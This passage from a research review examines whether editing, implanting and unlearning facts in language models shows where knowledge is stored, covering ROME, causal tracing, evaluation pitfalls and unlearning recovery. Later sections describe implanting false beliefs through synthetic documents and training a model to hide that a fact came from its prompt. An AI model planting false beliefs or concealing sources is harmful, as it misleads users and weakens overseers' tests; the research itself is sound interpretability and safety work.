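This calculation does not require the old output to contain "Paris". If *W* had given (0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower because another layer supplied the city, Λ would be (0.5, 1.5) and the edited layer would still output (1, 3). If that output were too weak to outweigh the other layer, the search for the value would find a stronger one, because it runs the whole model and checks its answer.

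MEMIT, a later method that Meng and others designed for editing many facts at once, spreads the update over several layers.

### The argument from editing to storage

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for virtually all of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For related subjects, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Stricter tests of whether a fact has changed give weaker results, but these edits clearly did more than make the model repeat one sentence.

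The researchers also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to rewordings at layer 18, close to where the causal effect of the MLPs had peaked. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store factual associations.

The argument is that a layer stored a fact if causal tracing points to that layer and an edit there changes the fact. This assumes that an edit would fail, or at least do clearly worse, in a layer that didn't store the fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, which makes the assumption doubtful for neighbouring layers. If they're right, a successful edit at layer 18 would be no surprise even if the original fact were in layer 14.

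Inferring a particular layer from tracing is also unreliable, since Benz and colleagues got different layers for different wordings of the same fact. Another question is whether edits to a given fact work better in the layers where tracing finds a stronger effect.

### Tracing scores and edit success

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had compared averages, which can agree even if tracing doesn't help locate the best layer for individual facts. Suppose traces peak in the early layers for 80% of facts, while edits work best there for all of them. The averages will match, but anyone who follows the trace for the other 20% will edit the wrong layer.

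Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default and MEMIT edits a range of layers around it, but many of the traces peaked outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact separately at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

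$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51, its score is 0.5. The tracing score is the share of the true answer's lost probability that returns when five neighbouring MLPs are restored together, using the token position where the effect is largest.

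If tracing finds the right place to edit, facts with a high tracing score at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing score and rewrite score at that layer was -0.13, so these facts were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

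The 94.7% needs some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so the failure there presumably accounts for most of the difference between layers. The high scores elsewhere also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did hardly better on rewordings of the edited prompt, where the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation and adding the tracing score raised that to 30.3%.

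Several other checks gave the same result. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different localisation method, which sets MLP outputs to zero. They also looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If a fact spread over many layers is easy to edit anywhere, tracing should have been most useful for these 74 facts, but it added only 0.2 percentage points.

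### Making the edit more like the trace

ROME makes a model give a false answer about an intact subject, while tracing restores the true answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Because of these differences, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some much closer to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, which adjusted the weights of either one layer or five by ordinary training.

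| Editing task | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer, with ROME | Most that tracing added, with any method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer likely | 94.7% | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives after noise | 29.4% | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 85.7% | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 |
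| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer despite noise in the subject | 42.2% | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing, which has the same input and goal as tracing, is the only task in which tracing scores had a noticeable positive relation to edit success. The relation was strongest with fine-tuning, while tracing added only 0.3 points with ROME. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

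The Fact Erasure result is harder to reconcile with the storage argument. An edit that inserts "Rome" might succeed anywhere by overpowering "Paris", but erasing "Paris" would seem to depend on finding where it is stored. Tracing was still no more useful for erasing than for inserting. However, erasure in this experiment only meant lowering the probability of the true answer, which a new signal from an unrelated layer could also do.

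### One layer for nearly every fact

Some later studies found a closer match between tracing and editing. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the two agreed closely across layers in one model but only loosely in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects gave better edits. The best position was the first word of the subject for spoken prompts and the last for text. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, these use averages over many facts, so they don't contradict the finding that tracing fails to predict the best layer for an individual fact.

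Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much an editor loses by using the same layer for every fact. They edited facts at each layer, using a refined version of ROME, and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On the false statements that Meng and colleagues assembled, accuracy on the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL was 98.7% with the best single layer and 100% with each fact's own best layer. In Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, the difference was 0.05 percentage points or less.

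The gap was wider on a dataset of longer biographical texts. In GPT-2 XL, editing each fact at its own best layer achieved 89.0%, compared with 82.6% for the best single layer and 68.9% for the layer chosen by causal tracing. In a further comparison, tracing beat a random choice of layer, so it has some value as a guide to the model as a whole.

The best layers to edit were largely the same across datasets but lay in different parts of the three networks. Datta and colleagues suggest that knowledge relevant for editing is unevenly distributed across the layers. But if edits worked best where the original fact was stored, nearly all facts would have to be in the same one or two layers, and the individual traces don't support that. It seems more likely that some layers suit the editing method. For example, the name's tokens may already form a recognisable subject at those layers, and there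 may be enough layers above them to use the new value.

### Edits through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a mechanism by which an edit can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. They started from activation patching, but instead of replacing a whole activation they replaced only its component along one direction, *d*. With $u_A$ for the neurons' activity at "Eiffel Tower" and $u_B$ for their activity at "Colosseum", the patched activity is

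$$u_{\text{patched}} = u_A + \big((u_B - u_A)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

where *d* has length 1. If this makes the model answer "Rome", one might conclude that *d* represents the city.

Suppose, however, that the activity consists of two numbers. The first differs between the landmarks, but no later part of the model responds to it. The second can change the answer, and negative values make "Rome" more likely, but in a normal run it is 0 for both landmarks. The Eiffel Tower's activity is (1, 0) and the Colosseum's is (-1, 0). If *d* points diagonally, along (1, 1), the patch changes the Eiffel Tower's activity to (0, -1). The second number is now negative, so the model answers "Rome". Replacing the whole activity with the Colosseum's would give (-1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

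The first number in this example is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected number to activate the dormant one. An MLP has many disconnected dimensions that a patch could use in this way. It has about four times as many neurons as outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity don't affect what it adds to the residual stream.

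Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction to make the model give the second subject's answer for the first subject. The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Replacing all of the layer's neuron activity with its activity for the other subject also had almost no effect. If the layer had been supplying the city, replacing everything in it should have mattered more than replacing one component.

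This applies to weight editing because every such patch has an equivalent rank-one edit:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad a = \big((u_B - u_A)\cdot d\big)\,Wd, \qquad b\cdot u_A = 1$$

For the Eiffel Tower, the edited matrix gives $W'u_A = Wu_A + a$, which is what the original matrix gives for the patched activity. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and affects every token, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences between the two in practice. In the longer version of their paper, they report that, conversely, an edit made with ROME is approximately the same as an intervention along one direction of the activations across a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL.

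The researchers expect dormant pathways wherever an MLP sits between two parts of the network that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose lower layers have identified the Eiffel Tower and attention in a higher layer reads the city. An MLP between them receives information about the tower even if it normally adds nothing about the city, and an edit can make it respond by writing "Rome" in the form that attention reads. In a simpler task, where GPT-2 small has to work out which of two names comes next, the researchers found an effective direction even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything about the task.

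### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Geiger is an author of both papers.

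In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) also attribute much of the problem to training. They compared learned patches with replacing the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. If a state is split into perpendicular parts and each is patched separately, their effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will tend to find such parts. In one small model, a single learned direction had three times the effect of the whole state. Across their experiments, changing only the training objective removed most of this kind of excess.

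A weight edit can change the answer by more than the layer normally contributes, whether the cause is a dormant pathway or an objective that rewards large effects, so the disagreement matters less here. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patches to activations and didn't test ROME, but ROME's search for a value also rewards a higher probability for the new answer. The evidence that facts can change through a dormant pathway comes from 40 pairs in one old model, so it doesn't establish that most successful edits work this way.

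### Editing at random places

When researchers test whether a location is special by comparing it with random ones, the result can depend on how good the edits are. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for truthfulness, rather than stored facts, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first Llama model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

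Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote its answers, they added the average difference in activations between true and false examples to those heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the model's truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

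Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as editing all the heads together, but editing 16 random heads often worked equally well. The chosen heads' earlier advantage probably came from the simpler edit, which used the same activation statistics as the probes that had selected the heads.

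Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time, because 16 heads might give an editor too much freedom. Five of the 24 were each as effective as training on all the heads, and none of those five had a particularly accurate probe.

The experiment edited activations to change how truthful a model is in general, so it doesn't show how many places would work for a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Many more heads might influence truthfulness than have access to the right information about one landmark. The 16 heads with accurate probes also kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. But for facts too, a successful edit at a chosen place isn't evidence that the place is special if an edit at a random place works equally well.

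When Meng and colleagues tried to insert false facts by changing the weights of knowledge neurons, the false answer was more probable than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit. The low success rate may mean that the neurons don't hold the facts, or that adding scaled word vectors to their weights is a poor way to edit them.

### Why tracing and editing disagree

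Hase and colleagues attribute the mismatch to information building up over the layers during recall. If several layers contribute to the fact, an edit to another layer can override what they added. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase gives the example of a fact that tracing places at layer 10. An edit at layer 5 or 15 will often work too, apparently because new information can enter the residual stream before or after layer 10.

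It is puzzling that the entry point matters so little, since later layers depend on what earlier ones produce. Meng and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers swapped BERT's layers as evidence that layer order hardly matters, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that order does matter. Hase recalls in the interview that swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by two or three points, while swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30.

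ROME may avoid much of this difficulty because it searches for a separate value at each layer. The vector that produces "Rome" from layer 5 can differ from the one that produces it from layer 15, because each search accounts for how the later layers process the vector. The method can therefore work even if the layers aren't interchangeable.

Another explanation is that restoring a fact and overwriting it are different tasks. Causal tracing shows where a clean state can bring back the true answer after the subject has been corrupted, while an edit has to override a true answer that the rest of the network may still be producing. The state at layer 20 could be enough to restore "Paris" even if layer 20 is a poor place to edit in "Rome". Fact Forcing supports this explanation to some extent, because corrupting the subject made tracing scores more informative. But they remained only weakly informative,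 so the difference between the tasks can't account for most of the mismatch.

Dormant pathways fit with both accounts. They could let an edit to one layer override a fact that the layer didn't supply, and tracing would miss them because copying a clean state doesn't activate a pathway that is inactive in clean runs. This explanation has the most direct experimental support of the group, because replacing the whole activation checks what the layer normally contributes. Recall in several steps helps explain why an override could work at so many layers.

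Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hase, suggested that the mismatch might disprove the assumption that a fact sits in one place. Hase agreed that this simple picture was probably wrong, and studies of recall provide independent evidence against it. But the editing results don't prove that facts lack a definite location. If edits can work in layers that don't hold a fact, then successful edits at any number of layers don't show that the fact is in those layers.

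### What an edit can establish

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is sufficient to change the model's answer. If the edit also works for new wordings, the layer must receive a fairly stable signal for the subject. If the model still places the Louvre in Paris after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, that signal must also distinguish the two landmarks. The layer's output must also reach the final prediction. These results show what the layer can detect and influence, and they would hold even if the layer had contributed nothing to the original answer.

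Comparing token positions tells us somewhat more about location. ROME works best on average at the last token of the subject, which suggests that the model has identified the subject by then and that later attention reads from that position. Hase and colleagues accept this as a useful result of causal tracing, but note that comparing positions for individual facts would be stronger evidence.

Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak and a strong sense of localisation. In the weak sense, a location only has to be somewhere an edit can change the behaviour, so any successful edit shows localisation. In the strong sense, the location has to be unique, or at least necessary. There may be useful standards in between, but they see none that a location could meet if it were no better than a random one.

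To use a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored, researchers would therefore need to edit the same fact at many other sites, including random ones, with a separately optimised edit of the same size at each. Edits at the proposed site should work clearly better than the others, and when tracing places facts in different layers, the best site to edit should differ accordingly. In the experiments on GPT-J, the best site did not vary with the layer that tracing identified.

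Even if edits clearly work best at one layer, that layer might just be the easiest place to insert a new signal. Researchers could also remove what the layer normally contributes for the Eiffel Tower, without writing in another city, and see whether the model loses "Paris" but keeps its other facts. If the model still answers "Paris", the layer may still have contributed to the original answer, because other parts of the network might compensate for the removal. Researchers could calibrate these tests on facts they had planted in weights of their choice. If edits to unrelated weights changed a planted fact just as easily, a successful edit wouldn't show where that fact was stored.

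## When a fact counts as changed or removed

Every argument that uses an edit to infer where a fact is stored assumes that the edit worked, so it matters how researchers test edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, had answered wrongly. They inserted the right answers with six editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, making each edit in a fresh copy of the model. By the tests customary in editing research, the edits succeeded 96.8% of the time on average. When the same edited models simply answered the questions, they were right 38.5% of the time.

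The questions came from three widely used question-answering datasets. They were somewhat harder than those in older editing benchmarks, but the added difficulty explains little of the gap. When the researchers changed only the test, average success across three models on Meng and colleagues' set of false statements fell from 96.5% to 55.7%.

### Four differences between the tests

One of the questions is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola". For simplicity, we treat each of his names as one token.

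The usual test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, with nothing before it. Yang and colleagues add a short instruction before the prompt, asking the model to answer the question.

The usual test also uses teacher forcing. Suppose the target answer is "Horacio Coppola", but the edited model's first word is "Francis". The test records an error, then continues as if the model had written "Horacio". Given the question and "Horacio", the model may well produce "Coppola", in which case the test records one error and one success. Without teacher forcing, the model would have continued from "Francis", perhaps with "Ford Coppola", and named the film director.

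Teacher forcing also reveals how long the answer should be. For a two-token answer, the test scores only two tokens and ignores whatever the model would write next. In ordinary use, a model has to stop by itself, and edited models often fail to. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the intended answer to a different question, "April 1st", and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

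The last difference is the metric, which is usually the share of tokens that match the target. The answer beginning with "Francis" would score 50% on that metric. Yang and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether the whole answer was correct.

They used 3,000 questions to measure the effect of each difference in Llama 3 8B. The table shows their results, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate codebook, while WISE stores them in a side memory and routes questions to it.

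| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

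For every method except GRACE, scores drop most when the model has to stop by itself. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. The instruction lowers the scores at first, but it also helps the models stop. Without the instruction, ROME would have ended at 47.8% and FT-M at 20.2%.

The test in the fourth row is probably the fairest way to decide whether a model contains a fact, because it still cuts answers to the right length but no longer supplies any of their content. The strictest test isn't necessarily better for this. A model that endlessly repeats "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is useless to anyone asking the question, but it has evidently learned to connect Röntgen with the prize.

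The choice of test also changes which editing method looks best. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 99.8% on the usual test and ROME 95.5%, but when the edited model answered normally, ROME scored 58.5% and WISE 21.6%. Pohl and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that the ranking of editing methods can change with the evaluation. They also manually checked a common scoring rule that searches the output for the target string, and found that it tends to count wrong answers as right.

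A successful edit may not last if more edits follow. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model, average success in ordinary answering fell to 12.4% in Llama 2, 8.9% in Mistral 7B and 6.5% in Llama 3. With ROME, it fell to 0.1% in all three. Single edits had left unrelated facts mostly intact, but after 1,000 edits the average score for preserving them was only 21.3%. In a smaller experiment, the team used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch was high right after those edits but fell sharply as later batches were added.

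### When the old fact comes back

An edited model can give the new answer to a plain question and still return to the old one in another context. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, they used ROME to change Llama 3 8B's answer about the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, it answered "Joe Biden".

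If *f′* is the edited model, *x* a prompt, *o* the old answer and *o\** the new one, an edit is superficial when some added text *a* reverses it:

$$f'(x) = o^* \qquad \text{but} \qquad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

The symbol ⊕ means that *a* comes directly before *x*. Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of added text: the Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question linking that answer to the subject. They tested edits made with ROME and with two later weight-editing methods, PMET and AlphaEdit. With the Wikipedia summary, the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after edits with AlphaEdit, 70.3% with PMET and 55.0% with ROME, although AlphaEdit had a perfect score on the usual measure of success. With the question, it returned in between 34% and 40% of cases for all three methods.

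Xie and colleagues built their test sets from cases that had already met the definition, so these percentages don't give the share of all edits that are superficial. The added text always contains or describes the old answer, so a model might say "Joe Biden" because the name is in the prompt, whether or not its weights still connect him with the office. One could check this by putting a third name in the question. If the model answered with that name, it would be taking the answer from the prompt.

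Xie and colleagues looked for the source of the old answer inside the edited models. At the last token of the subject, the added text weakened the new answer in the lower layers, but the old answer still ranked below it. The old answer overtook the new one only at the end of the prompt, in the upper layers, where certain attention heads made it more likely. The researchers conclude that these heads' output matrices encode the old fact. ROME changes only MLP weights, so anything attention weights hold about the president would survive the edit. That would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that some heads link a subject's name directly to the answer. However, heads that copy a name from earlier in the prompt would also make the old answer more likely in the upper layers.

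### Consequences and the depth of a belief

A changed fact should also change whatever depends on it, but a triple rarely specifies what that includes. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, either the French built it there or somebody moved it, and anyone testing the consequences has to assume one or the other. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided some of this ambiguity. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and implications. They then tested how far a model behaves as if that world were real. They call this the depth of the model's belief, meaning how closely the model uses, defends and represents an implanted fact as it would one learned in ordinary training.

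They implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others changed an earlier event, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible facts contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

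Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting:** They had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and used the most effective one.
- **Weight edits:** They broke the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic documents:** They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the fact as true, then fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

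The tests of generality tested the fact indirectly. For the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to, in separate tests, write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents did well except on some of the least plausible facts. Weight edits did poorly, often getting one part or consequence of the fact into the model without the rest.

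The researchers tested robustness in three ways. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though they again abandoned the least plausible facts more easily. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer had a negligible effect on how often the model maintained six implanted facts.

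Even so, the same weights could pass one test and fail another. A model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

To test internal representation, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. Whether a fact was implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, except for the least plausible facts. By this test, prompting implants a fact about as well as training on documents does, although prompted models abandon the fact under pressure.

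A stricter version trained the probe on examples of implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on statements about the remaining one. This probe could find any single direction in the activations that marked implanted falsehoods as false. It caught most of the falsehoods, and the ones it missed were plausible facts that the model had learned from synthetic documents, including all those about events after the end of its training data and three of the five about earlier events.

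A probe that distinguishes implanted facts from real ones may be detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the strict probe relied on this difference. The comparison also disadvantages weight edits relative to the other methods, because researchers designed those edits to replace one object in one triple, not to convey a whole set of related facts.

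The most successful method in these tests, fine-tuning on documents, adjusts weights without first singling out a layer that might hold the old fact, while AlphaEdit belongs to a family of methods that began with localisation. This doesn't show that facts have no location. The documents may have worked because they state the fact in many contexts, as the varied biographies did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' variety was a key reason they worked better than paraphrases of a single description.

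### Believing a fact that is only in the prompt

Prompted models failed the robustness tests partly because they treated the false fact as something they had been told. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train this habit away. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict synthetic documents about many false facts, placing a one-sentence statement of the relevant fact before each document, in a marked field of the system prompt. They then put a false fact that had not appeared in training in the field and questioned the model as usual.

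A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the field or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on the fact, but those responses nearly always mentioned its source.

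On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model did almost as well as models that had each learned one of the facts from synthetic documents. It did less well when a user told it twice that it was wrong. It also did worse on events after the end of its training data, where it had no prior knowledge and more often attributed the information to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens on activations to count how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. These words appeared far more often when the original model dealt with a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

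The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on some tests to the level of the models trained on one fact each. But the reward was nearly identical to the measure of belief, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. The researchers warn that this makes the behavioural tests harder to trust.

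The experiment makes it harder to use depth of belief as a sign that a fact is stored in the weights. Training changed the weights so that the model generally treats whatever is in the field as true, but the new facts came only from the prompt. Yet the model drew consequences from them much as it would from facts in its weights. To find out whether the weights contain a fact, a researcher also has to remove it from the prompt and test the model again.

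### Whether deleted facts are still there

Researchers also try to remove facts from models, which is called unlearning. One test is to ask the model about those facts afterward and check whether it still answers correctly. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that wrong answers don't show whether the model has lost a fact or has only become unable or unwilling to state it.

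Their definition of removal doesn't mention the model's answers at all. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949, θ the weights after training on that answer, and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact completely if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information. In other words, the weights after unlearning would give no clue to the answer, and would have come out the same, apart from random variation, if the true year had been 1949. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

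Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. One of their datasets consists of twentieth-century events and their years, such as the accession of Juan Carlos I in 1975 and the release of Pac-Man in 1980. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others with four-choice questions. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help date Juan Carlos's accession, so if retraining on one set of facts brings back the other, the information was presumably still in the weights after unlearning.

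They tried three ways of unlearning. One raised the model's error on the facts while keeping it low on other text, another disturbed the model's activations on text about the unwanted subject, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They compared the retrained model with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

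For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Accuracy on the dates was often still high after retraining even when stronger unlearning had badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger then set up a case in which they knew roughly where the facts were. They made up people and birth years, and trained only the lower half of the model's layers on them until the model was right 98% of the time. To unlearn some of the birth years, they changed only the upper half, leaving the weights trained on the facts untouched. Accuracy on the birth years to be unlearned fell to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the ones they wanted to keep was 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the supposedly forgotten birth years back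 up to 83%.

The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birth years by ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. Retraining still recovered most of the facts after the method that disturbs activations, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. That is close to what complete removal would give, since a model that guesses among four answers has a recovery rate of 28% if the original model scores 90%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, facts planted by fine-tuning may be a poor guide to how firmly a model holds what it learned in its original training, and experiments that use planted facts to check methods for locating knowledge would be weaker evidence.

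Retraining a model on some of the removed facts can show that others survived, but failure to recover them doesn't prove that they are gone. Deeb and Roger expect the method to work when the model has learned to suppress a group of facts as a whole, because retraining on some of them can undo the suppression for all. If unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, recovering one might not bring back the others.

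### Tests that teach the answers

The argument from retraining fails if the retraining teaches the model the deleted facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can happen with a popular benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before the benchmark existed, so it can't have known anything about the authors. After they fine-tuned it on between 100 and 500 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose substantially. The biographies evidently share patterns that make some answers easier to guess. A researcher could have mistaken the same improvement for recovered knowledge in a model that had learned and then unlearned the authors.

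Deeb and Roger checked for this by retraining a model that had never learned the invented birth years on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, so the questions revealed little about the answers. They can't run the same check on the dates of real events, because Llama 3 learned those in its original training, yet the evidence for recovery is strongest on those dates. It still seems unlikely that 628 dates could teach a model the years of 157 unrelated events, and accuracy also recovered to 83% on the invented birth years, which nobody could have guessed.

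A long prompt can bring in information too. Some tests search for a string of tokens that, placed before any question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly again. Feng and colleagues calculated how much such a string could hold. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits:

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$$

In the study that Feng and colleagues examined, a string of that length had brought accuracy on a test of almost 1,300 four-choice questions to about 55%. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the string was long enough to contain them. It may not have, especially since the earlier researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small model on the test answers, optimised a string on that model, and gave the string to the original model, which had not been trained on the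 answers. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, though some of that gain may have come from better handling of multiple-choice questions in general.

The format of the answer also matters. In the larger model, the optimised string gave 53.9% accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Retrained models seemed to recover nearly everything when they chose a letter, but much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' text. One unlearning method made the deleted answers harder to extract than in the original model under one format, and easier under another.

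Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and report results in several formats. They also suggest a stricter measure, the adversarial compression ratio, which compares the length of a text *y* with that of the shortest prompt *x\** that makes the model reproduce it exactly:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a five-token prompt is enough to make the model produce a twenty-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the model probably supplied much of the passage itself. An earlier study applied this measure to a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books and found that the ratio for information about the books hadn't changed. A high ratio after unlearning is good evidence that the text is still in the weights, but a low one proves little, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any particular text about it.

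*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave facts that come back when a prompt emphasises the right keywords, or to damage the model much more widely. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which deals with machine unlearning in general, recommends comparing the internal representations of an unlearned model with those of a model retrained without the deleted data. The retrained model would give researchers a standard for the absence of a fact, but for a large language model this would mean repeating the original training, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

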